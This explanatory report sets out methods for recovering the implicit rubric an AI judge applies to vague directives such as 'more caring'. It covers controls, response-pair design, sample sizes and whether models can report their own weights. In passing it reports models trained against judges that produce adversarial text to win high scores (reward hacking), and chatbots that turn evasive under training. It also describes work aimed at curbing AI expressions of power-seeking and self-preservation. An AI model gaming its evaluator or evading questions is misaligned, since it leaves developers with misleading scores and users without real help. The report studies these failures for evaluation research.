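# How to find out which criteria an AI judge applies to a vague instruction

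## What an AI judge does with a vague instruction

An AI judge is a language model prompted to score a response or to pick the better of two. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as a mapping from an item and some context, such as a question or a list of criteria, to a verdict, which can be a winner, a tie or a score. Developers use AI judges for qualities that have no answer key, such as whether a condolence letter is tactful. An ordinary program can't check that, and paying people to read thousands of letters is slow and expensive.

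In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave the approach its usual name and described its common forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Pairwise comparison becomes harder to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. GPT-4, the strongest judge in the study, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

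A reward model does a related job. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which the preferred one is labeled, until it can give any single response a numerical score. A pairwise judge reads two responses together, but *JudgeBench* (2024) points out that a reward model scores each one separately. The response with the higher score wins. During reinforcement learning, the model in training produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

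*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of AI judges into evaluation, model improvement and data construction. Evaluation includes benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, where a judge's verdicts determine how chatbots rank. For model improvement, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two methods. Developers can train a reward model on the judge's preference labels, or use the judge's output directly as the reward. In both, the trained model learns to produce whatever the judge favours. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers used a large model's preferences to train smaller judges, then trained other models against those judges. The models trained against reasoning judges got high scores from the large model by producing adversarial text, and the same kind of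 text fooled the judges used in Arena-Hard.

### Why a value word is not yet a criterion

AI judges can work without precise instructions, and often do. A vague instruction names a value without saying what counts as having it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or B" as an example of how not to prompt a judge, next to a version that lists accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness. Members of the public who were invited to write principles for an AI produced "choose the response that has the most good qualities", which is barely more specific.

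Chehbouni and colleagues borrow a scheme from political science that helps to locate the gap. Researchers start with a background concept, which covers everything a word might mean. They narrow it to a systematized concept, which is a working definition, and then devise a procedure for producing scores. With a vague instruction, the judge receives only a background concept but must still produce scores. Something has to take the place of the missing definition and scoring procedure, because "caring" by itself doesn't favour A or B. Supplying a definition is of limited help. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Hu and others in which models frequently applied their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

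*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous words from vague ones. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to bodily, emotional or reputational harm, while a vague word such as "tall" has one meaning with no sharp boundary. A "vague directive" can have both problems, and writing more may not fix them. A definition can specify which kind of harm counts and still leave many cases where nobody can say whether there is enough of it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's detailed rubric for detecting political bias, which itself uses terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". A judge that must return a label has to interpret these terms too, and independently trained models often interpret them differently.

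Anthropic's 2023 post *Claude's Constitution*, however, reports that a broad principle asking for "wise, peaceful, and ethical" responses worked remarkably well in training, while much longer and more specific principles tended to generalise worse. If that holds, developers have a reason to keep using vague instructions and to find out which criteria their judges apply to them.

### The more caring reply

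Suppose a judge reads pairs of replies to people asking for advice, with the instruction "choose the more caring reply". This example is hypothetical, and any numbers given for it in this report are made up.

One message comes from a woman whose brother has stopped answering her calls after a quarrel. Reply A tells her how painful that must be and suggests a family counsellor, in 120 words. Reply B, at 220 words, offers no sympathy but gives her a plan: write a short letter, apologise for one specific thing, then leave him alone for two weeks. A reader who takes caring to mean warmth will choose A, while one who takes it to mean looking after someone's interests may well choose B.

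The replies differ in at least four attributes, or features that can vary between responses: acknowledging feelings, giving concrete steps, hedging or referring the person to a professional, and length. An attribute becomes a criterion when the judge rewards or penalises it under the directive. A rubric is a set of criteria with their relative importance, and a judge's implicit rubric is the unwritten one that best explains its verdicts. A judge can have an implicit rubric even if the model contains no list of rules. If its verdicts are mostly noise, its implicit rubric will explain very little about them.

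Researchers can put numbers on a rubric with a logistic model of the choice:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots + w_k d_k)}}$$

Each $d$ is reply A's value on one attribute minus reply B's. Each $w$ is a weight that measures how strongly that attribute moves the verdict when the other measured attributes stay fixed. If the weighted differences add up to zero, the model predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either reply.

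Suppose the imaginary judge has a weight of 1.2 for acknowledging feelings, 0.5 for concrete steps, 0.4 for hedging or a referral, and 0.3 for every extra hundred words. Compared with B, reply A gains 1.2 for acknowledging feelings and 0.4 for hedging or a referral, but loses 0.5 on concrete steps and 0.3 on length. The total is 0.8, so the judge should choose A about 69% of the time. If B also acknowledged feelings without getting longer, A would lose its 1.2 advantage. The total would fall to −0.4, and the judge should then choose A about 40% of the time.

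An explicit rubric states the weight of each criterion. In the training setup described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge answers true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total of the positive weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives a weighted sum of criterion scores as the basic form of such rewards. Under a vague instruction, the weights are unknown and have to be inferred from the verdicts. Sometimes the verdicts come with probabilities, which carry more information than the winner alone. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the judge answers with a single letter, and the researchers record the probabilities the model assigned to A and B.

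The formula adds up the attributes and applies the same weights to every question, which are strong assumptions. It would not fit a judge that rewards concrete steps for someone with a tax problem but penalises them for someone in mourning, unless the researcher added a term for the kind of question.

### "Do what's best for humanity"

In 2023 Anthropic ran a large experiment with a directive far vaguer than "caring". It built on the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model that followed a short list of written principles, the constitution. The training has two stages. In the first, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful replies using principles drawn at random, and the developers fine-tune a model on the rewrites. In the second, the fine-tuned model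 writes two replies to each prompt. A feedback model, acting as the AI judge, receives the pair as a multiple-choice question together with one of sixteen principles. The probabilities it gives to the options become labels for a reward model, which is then used in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way.

The principles left room for behaviour they didn't ask for. Models that trained for too long began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. The sample principle that Bai and colleagues print asks for what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and doesn't mention reassurance. People also apply criteria that a vague instruction doesn't state. When Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers simply for the more harmless reply, they probably favoured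 evasive ones, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their older reward models learned to reward evasion as a result.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn general ethical behaviour from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They wrote nine phrasings of it and drew one at random for each comparison. Some are vague, such as the request for the reply that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Others come closer to stating a criterion, such as the request for the reply that puts the good of humanity above the AI's own interests.

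A language model with 175 billion parameters wrote the 97,706 questions. It started from five traits that Kundu and colleagues considered worrying in an AI: a stated desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on a self-identity. A typical question is "Would you describe yourself as ambitious?" A smaller model wrote two replies to each question. A 175-billion-parameter feedback model, with no fine-tuning for the task, then chose between them under one of the nine phrasings, and its probabilities became the training labels for a reward model.

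The cleanest comparison trained two reward models on the same questions and pairs of replies, changing only the principles used to label them. One set of principles targeted the five traits, for example by asking for "less of a desire for power and control". The other was the humanity principles. Kundu and colleagues tested both models on nine sets of roughly a thousand questions, counting how often each preferred the harmless answer. For some traits the humanity version came close to the targeted one. It did worst on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, perhaps because an AI's talk of identity is only weakly related to the good of humanity. On these traits the humanity principles seemed to work only at the largest model size. Another reward model, trained on the broader set of 97,706 questions, was better at spotting ordinary harmful replies than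 one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Kundu and colleagues then trained three chatbots from the same starting point on the same prompts, each against a different reward model. The two that used humanity labels expressed much less interest in power or survival than the one that used standard Constitutional AI labels. When the reward model also included human judgements of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the humanity chatbot about as helpful as the standard one and nearly as harmless. Without those judgements, it became evasive after about 250 training steps. When asked whether it had a right to self-identity, it replied that it was "not designed to have opinions or rights about self-identity or anything else".

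So changing the principle measurably changed the reward model, but the experiment did not test which criteria the feedback model applied when asked what was "best for humanity". The chatbots' replies suggest some candidates, such as disclaiming desires, deferring to human control, declining to hold opinions and sending the person to a human expert. But those replies are only indirect evidence, because the feedback model's verdicts shaped them through a reward model and a round of reinforcement learning. The questions were also mostly about AI itself, so a judge that equated the good of humanity with modest talk from AI might have produced much the same labels as one with a richer idea of human welfare. Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that the approach leaves interpretation to the AI, and they expect the interpretation to be "culture-bound" and to vary with language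 and era.

Anthropic has since changed its method. The list of principles it published in 2023 included several of the humanity phrasings. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the values it names. Claude still ranks possible responses, now using that document, and the rankings can be used to train later models, so how a model interprets value words can still affect its successors.

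### What it would mean to recover the rubric

Anyone who wants to know how an AI judge interpreted "humanity" or "caring" has to decide whether to predict the judge's verdicts, identify what causes them, or describe the computation inside the model that produces them. "Recovering the rubric" can mean any of the three.

Prediction is the easiest to check. A rubric predicts well if it picks the same winner as the judge on pairs that nobody used to build it. Suppose "pick the longer reply" matches 80% of the caring judge's verdicts on such pairs. The judge might still ignore length and favour replies that acknowledge feelings, which also tend to be longer. In that case, the rule would stop predicting well on replies from a chatbot that was warm but brief. Chehbouni and colleagues raise a similar worry about the figures that made AI judges popular, since a judge's scores can correlate with human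 scores without anyone knowing which aspect of human judgement they track.

To identify a cause of a judge's verdicts, a researcher has to change something and see whether the verdict changes. Zheng and colleagues tested padding this way. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7% of the time. These models are old and the figures are of historical interest, but the experiment tested the effect of padding more directly than any measure of agreement with human raters could have. Knowing a cause can still be of little use for predicting verdicts. If adding a line of sympathy flips a quarter of the caring judge's verdicts, sympathy is a cause, but knowing this would help very little in guessing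 the winners when nearly every reply already contains such a line.

An account of the internal computation can distinguish judges that behave alike. Two judges asked to pick the more caring reply might agree on every pair and respond the same way to every edit anyone has tried, while one tracks something like warmth across the whole reply and the other detects stock phrases such as "I'm so sorry". They would disagree about a reply that was warm in unfamiliar words. But information found inside a model may not affect its verdict, because a model can encode much about a text that it never uses. For example, its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may carry information about a reply's length even if the verdict doesn't depend on that information.

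The weights in the logistic formula can be misread in the same way. A researcher who fits them to whatever pairs are available learns which attributes are correlated with winning in those pairs. To interpret a weight of 1.2 as the effect of adding a sentence of sympathy, the researcher needs pairs in which sympathy varies independently of length and anything else that might affect the verdict, or edits that change only the sympathy.

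## Choosing the instructions, response pairs and controls

If a judge asked for the more caring reply picks the more sympathetic one in 70% of pairs, the word "caring" may not be the reason, because the judge might pick the same replies when asked for the better one. A researcher can check this by running a control instruction, "choose the better response", on the same pairs. The control verdicts show the judge's default preferences, and any differences between the two sets of verdicts show the effect of asking for "caring".

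### The control directive

A judge's default preference can override an explicit criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and reversed the criterion the judge had to apply while leaving the replies unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but this one did so for only 16.8% of the replies written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

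Judges also fail to keep criteria separate. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgements in which the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on a single factor, which the researchers named Quality. Human raters have the same habit, known as the halo effect. On two sets of school essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of two human raters.

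The control should differ from the directive in only one word. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) offers a model for this. It kept a general judging prompt, appended one sentence naming a criterion, and settled the wording of each such sentence before collecting any data. The rest of the prompt matters because it can also change verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had judges mark answers as accurate or inaccurate, and found that detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points. If the directive were a paragraph about caring and the control were a single line, a difference in verdicts could come from either the meaning of the word or the length of the prompt.

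One wording of each instruction is too few. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two prompts meant to be equivalent produced different majority winners in 5 of 20 cases. It therefore makes sense to run "stronger" and "preferable" alongside "better", and "kinder" and "more compassionate" alongside "more caring". If the judge's choices under "more caring" differ from its choices under "better" no more often than its choices under "stronger" do, then "caring" has no measurable effect beyond that of rewording. Another simple check is to run "Choose the less caring response", since a judge that follows the word should then pick the other response.

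Suppose the weight for acknowledging feelings is 1.2 under "caring" and 0.9 under "better". The word "caring" then accounts for only 0.3 of the weight. That difference helps show how the model interprets "caring", but anyone who wants to know what a training set will reward still needs the full 1.2. The difference can mislead if one instruction makes the judge more consistent, because all the weights under that instruction then tend to grow together, which is weak evidence about any particular criterion.

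### Pairs that differ in the right ways

If two replies are equally sympathetic, comparing them can't show whether a judge prefers sympathy. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the features that vary between paired responses a dataset's measurable preferences. Its expressed preferences are the features that predict which response wins. The paper studies human choices, but the distinction applies equally well to an AI judge. The measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a researcher can list them before collecting any verdicts.

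Movva and colleagues' comparison of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, shows how much the choice of response pairs matters. Both datasets contain people's choices between chatbot replies, from conversations that participants were asked to make "values-guided". PRISM's first replies came from 21 models, sampled independently. Community Alignment's came from one model, prompted to write several replies at once that represented "diverse values". Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a dense vector as a few active features, Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's replies differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's replies had a fairly constant style but differed in substance, such as whether they offered practical steps or advice about mindset, and whether they recommended luxury or budget options.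 Running a judge on PRISM could therefore show how it treats refusals, but probably not whether it favours budget travel.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built Community Alignment, explain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* why even 21 models may not produce varied replies. For example, when a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but nobody can choose the religious reply if the model never writes it. Across 21 models and a set of everyday prompts, groups of four ordinary samples included a reply with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one with "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, 30% of the time. Asking for diverse values in a single request raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

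Zhang and colleagues then had a GPT-4o judge compare replies to PRISM's prompts and choose whichever better fitted a stated value. They fine-tuned models on the judge's choices and compared each with its original version. Models trained on choices between PRISM's own replies won close to half the time, roughly what chance would give. When the replies had been written to be diverse, the win rate rose to around 70–90%. The judge's instruction stated the value in both cases, but PRISM's replies differed too little for the judge to apply it well. If the instruction had been vague, a researcher using PRISM's replies could easily have concluded that the judge didn't apply the value at all.

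For the caring judge, a researcher could ask a model for four replies that care in different ways: one comforts, one gives a plan, one offers frank criticism, and one leaves the decision to the person. The pool should also include ordinary replies, since the judge will be used on those. Deliberately varied replies may also be irrelevant to the prompt, which makes the judge's choices harder to interpret. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a reply's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Likewise, a judge that rejects a religious answer to a tax question may be penalising irrelevance.

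Another option is to choose pairs that divide judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21 judges on 50,013 pairs, asking for overall verdicts and separate comparisons on 87 attributes. They selected 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges with a definite verdict sided with the minority. Such pairs often contain real trade-offs. On one question about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the better reply, although all 19 found the same reply more specific. Contested pairs are useful for finding criteria, but they aren't typical. Judges agreed with each other on 74.0% of verdicts in the full collection and 49.8% in the selected part, so estimating how well a rubric predicts verdicts requires a random sample.

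### Running the judge

**Reply order.** Every pair should go to the judge twice, with the replies swapped the second time, because a judge may favour one position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how often each of 21 judges chose the first reply. The rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Some judges favour the second reply. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 794 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever reply came second, and one on which it chose whichever came first. An early version of the *JudgeSense* benchmark (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) always put the correct reply first, so a judge that answered "A" every time got a perfect score, whereas it would score 50% if each pair were shown in both orders.

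When the judge's verdicts differ between the two orders, it is better to keep both and add a term for position to the logistic model. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks a winner at random in such cases, which may suit a tournament but adds noise to a rubric. Dropping the pair would lose a close call in which a minor criterion might have been decisive. Including a few pairs of identical replies, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does, measures position bias directly.

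**Ties.** Allowing ties means the judge doesn't have to choose between responses it considers equal, but it can also hide real differences. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) built pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. As the instructions to ignore citation style became stricter, judges began calling such pairs ties. A reasonable default is to show each pair in both orders and require a choice each time, since a judge with no real preference will often change its choice when the order is reversed. However, a judge forced to choose might use a criterion it would otherwise ignore, such as length, so it is worth adding a smaller run with ties allowed.

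**Reasoning.** A judge can explain itself before the verdict or return only a label. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 500 prompts and found that the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% with the label-only version. That version also dropped other instructions, including one to write a reference answer first, so the missing reasoning may not be the whole cause. Labels are cheaper, and they let a researcher read off the probabilities of A and B, which removes the noise of sampling a single answer. However, the format should match the judge people actually use, because a rubric recovered from bare labels may not describe the same model when it reasons first.

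**Repeats.** Some verdicts change when the same setup runs again, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates this noise from the variation between questions and shows that repeats reduce only the noise. In its worked example, a second run per question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and further runs can never bring the total reduction above two thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. Two runs per pair are therefore enough for most purposes, and any further runs are better used on new pairs. The paper also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. A judge that chose response A 55% of the time may then choose it every time, which hides how close the call was.

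**Version and test set.** *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that providers sometimes update models without changing the version name. Using a dated version, where the provider offers one, and running the directive and the control on the same day help guard against this. Some pairs should be set aside for testing before anyone looks at the verdicts. Cao and colleagues held back 25% of the pairs from each source. All replies to the same message should stay on the same side of the split, so that the rubric isn't tested on pairs that closely resemble the ones used to build it.

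### How many pairs are enough

Take 400 independent pairs in which exactly one reply acknowledges the person's feelings. Let $p$ be the share in which the judge chooses that reply. Near 50%, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 4.9 points either side. Reliable detection needs a larger effect than that. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the conventional target of an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, which requires an effect of about 2.80 standard errors. Here that is 7 points, so the judge would have to choose the sympathetic reply about 57% of the time. If everything else is balanced, this corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.28 in the logistic formula. The study would usually miss a weight of 0.1.

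Suppose the replies differ on a criterion in only 10% of the pairs. Then only 40 pairs provide direct information about it, the standard error rises to 7.9 points, and the smallest effect the study can reliably detect is about 22 points. Reliably detecting a 7-point effect would take 4,000 pairs, or 800 if the replies were written so that half the pairs differ on the criterion.

Testing "caring" and "better" on the same response pairs makes it possible to detect a smaller difference between them. If the two directives produce different winners in 20% of 400 pairs, the standard error of the change in $p$ is about $\sqrt{0.20/400}$, or 2.2 points, and the smallest detectable change is about 6.3 points. With a separate set of 400 pairs for each directive, it would be 9.9 points. Kotawala warns that common sample-size calculators are easy to misuse here. In one example, adjusting their output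 for pairing in the obvious way gave 515 items when the correct number was 1,028.

These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. A pair judged in both orders still counts as one pair, and pairs built from the same message are related. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. If each of 100 messages supplies four pairs, and the results within a message have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$. The 400 pairs then give about as much information as 210 independent pairs.

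Testing more attributes further increases the smallest effect the design can detect. With 20 attributes, a standard correction for multiple tests raises it from 7 points to about 9.7. Attributes with measured effects below that threshold may still influence the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 36 of their 87 usable estimates were smaller than the smallest effect their design could detect, and described them as uninformative rather than as evidence of no effect.

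### Failures that start with the pairs

If the more sympathetic response in a pair is nearly always the longer one, the fitted weights for sympathy and length will have wide intervals and change a lot when the researcher refits them on half the data. A rule that only counts words may predict the verdicts almost as well as the full rubric. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models given only the surface form of responses could reproduce 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets.

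Correcting for length can introduce the opposite bias. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, made sure that preferred responses were no longer than rejected ones, and Chen and colleagues found that the shorter response was then the correct one in 59.7% of pairs. The word-counting rule is worth running again after any such correction. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges under a general instruction, so a strong length effect in a new study is a reason to inspect the pairs before attributing the effect to the judge.

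Factual errors can outweigh every other difference between two replies. If one reply gives the sister dangerous or false advice, most judges will choose the other whatever the instruction says. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the main judges chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time even when the instructions changed. When this happens, "caring" and "better" produce nearly the same winners, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, partly for this reason. Replies that give advice need a separate check for factual mistakes.

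If the two replies in a pair are too similar, the verdict flips with the order in which the judge sees them. If an attribute hardly varies across the pairs, the interval around its weight will be very wide, and readers may mistake the weight for zero. If all the warm replies came from one chatbot, the chatbot's name will predict the verdicts as well as warmth does, and no analysis of those pairs can show whether the judge likes warmth or something else about that chatbot's writing. The researcher needs warm replies from other chatbots and cold ones from this one.

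## Asking the judge for its criteria

The cheapest way to learn how a judge interprets "caring" is to ask it. A few dozen calls produce a readable list of criteria before anyone pays for thousands of verdicts. The list will sound sensible whether or not it is accurate, because a language model can describe what most people mean by "caring" without using that description to choose between replies.

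### How to ask

A researcher can ask the judge for a rubric before it sees any replies. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a prompt for this. The judge reads only the user's message, sketches what a strong answer would need, and writes four to seven criteria, each phrased as a question that someone could check on its own. To study a vague instruction such as "pick the more caring reply", a researcher could add it to the prompt and ask which criteria the judge will use to choose.

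However, judging with a written rubric can change the verdicts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used model-written rubrics, so at least one verdict in eight changed. It is therefore better to ask for the rubric in a separate conversation from the verdicts, unless the judge also writes a rubric first in normal use.

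The survey also reports that model-written rubrics favour surface features such as format and length, and neglect unstated requirements such as safety limits. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges were right on only about 25–30% of safety comparisons when they used self-generated rubrics, against more than 90% with human-written ones. These figures measure agreement with people, but a rubric that people would reject could still accurately describe what the judge rewards. Whether it does can be checked only against the judge's own verdicts.

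Asking for an explanation after each verdict takes little extra compute. A second model can tag the attributes mentioned in each explanation, and the researcher can count them. The count for sympathy should cover only pairs in which one reply is more sympathetic than the other, since the judge has no reason to mention sympathy in the rest.

A judge's list of criteria and its explanations don't give the weight of each criterion, and without weights the criteria may not determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives an example in which response A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and B wins by the same margin under another. Judges pick a winner even when the criteria don't support one. The paper's instructions prohibited extra weights and majority voting, yet all 577 of the unsupported picks that stayed the same in both orders went to the response that won on more criteria.

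One useful approach is to ask the judge to rate each attribute, say from −100 for strongly penalised to 100 for strongly rewarded. Another is to ask which of two criteria matters more, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does to set rubric weights. It asks about each pair in both display orders and flags contradictory answers for review. A contradiction shows that the answer is unstable, not that the two criteria matter equally. In either case, the researcher should supply the attribute list and include features the judge is unlikely to mention unprompted, such as length and which reply came first.

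### Scoring the answer

The test of a self-report is whether the stated weights match the weights that a logistic model estimates from the judge's choices. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. If $s_i$ is the stated weight of attribute $i$ and $w_i$ the estimated one, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(w_i - \bar{w})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \; \sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two sets of weights rise and fall together exactly, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

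The attributes need comparable units before the judge's stated weights can be correlated with its estimated ones. The imaginary caring judge's estimated weights were 1.2 for feelings, 0.5 for steps, 0.4 for hedging and 0.3 per hundred words. Suppose it states weights of 90, 70, −20 and 0. The correlation is 0.78, which looks good. But if the replies range from 100 to 400 words, the difference between the shortest and longest is worth 0.9, which makes length the second most important attribute. Using 0.9 instead of 0.3 lowers the correlation to 0.51. A real study needs many more than four attributes, because a correlation over so few can easily be high by chance.

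The correlation between a judge's self-reported weights and its estimated weights also needs a baseline. Cao and colleagues estimated weights for 21 judges. Each judge's weights were highly reproducible when they split the data in half, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, and the weights of different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. On attributes like theirs, a self-report with a correlation of 0.6 is about as accurate as another judge's weights, so it may describe AI judges in general and contain nothing specific to this one.

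### Models that could report their weights

Researchers rarely know how much weight a model actually gives each criterion, so its self-reports are hard to check. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training known weights into the models. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker and left the weights out of the training data.

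They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and estimated the weights from those choices by logistic regression. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making a decision and to report only "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions". They averaged the answers to ten such prompts per character.

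The weights that the fine-tuned GPT-4o reported correlated at .54 with those estimated from its choices. For GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was .50. When the researchers put the same questions to the base models, before fine-tuning, the answers correlated at .10 and −.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights. The fine-tuned models can't just have been guessing what people usually want from a condo, since the base models could have made the same guess. They also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations. But fine-tuning on choices may also have taught them to give matching descriptions without inspecting how they choose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

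Fine-tuning the models again on accurate reports raised the correlations to .74 and .75. The researchers trained them on reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The improvement carried over to preferences the researchers had not installed, such as the models' own ideas of which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. For 100 new characters of this kind, the correlation rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

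The test with new characters is the closest to ordinary AI judging, since nobody deliberately trains a judge to hold a particular idea of caring. But the test did not use random weights, so a model's choices for Jean Valjean and its description of his tastes could both come from general knowledge. The starting correlations of .46 and .40 may reflect little else. The task was also easier than judging replies, because the models chose between short tables of numbers and did not have to detect sympathy in a page of prose. Both models date from 2024.

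### Signs of an accurate report inside the model

A model can learn to choose well long before it can accurately report how it chooses. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen3-32B, storing the new preferences in an adapter, a small set of added weights. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at .82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about .25. By step 3,000, the figures were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

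The researchers wanted to know whether the accurate reports came from the same computation as the choices, since a model could describe its preferences correctly for unrelated reasons. They trained another small adapter on each of the early and late versions of the model, using the same data for the same new character. They kept 32 such pairs. In every pair, both models chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported its preferences accurately.

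The researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the adapter contributes to an output. They increased the adapter's strength from zero to full in small steps and used gradients to estimate each part's share of the resulting change. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, which gave two sets of importance scores. If choosing and reporting depend on the same parts, the two sets should be similar.

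The similarity between the patterns for reporting and choosing averaged 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no similarity. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. In the accurate group, layer 38 was the most important for both tasks, while in the other group layer 38 was the most important for reporting and layer 49 for choosing. To check for a causal link, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

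The method doesn't require anyone to check the report's content, which would be useful for a judge whose criteria nobody knows. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so they can't be used to tell whether a particular model's report is accurate. Within a single model, the similarity scores correlated only weakly (.20) with how accurately it reported each character's preferences. Atkinson and colleagues tested only simple preferences over five listed attributes, and only preferences stored in an adapter. An ordinary judge's idea of "caring" is spread through the whole model, with no adapter to turn up and down. The method also requires access to the model's weights, as does probing the activations for particular information.

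### What people know about their own choices

Psychologists have also asked whether people can accurately report the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop survey in which 52 people picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. AI judges also favour replies in certain positions, so a judge that picks whichever reply comes second and cites its warmth as the reason would be making a similar mistake.

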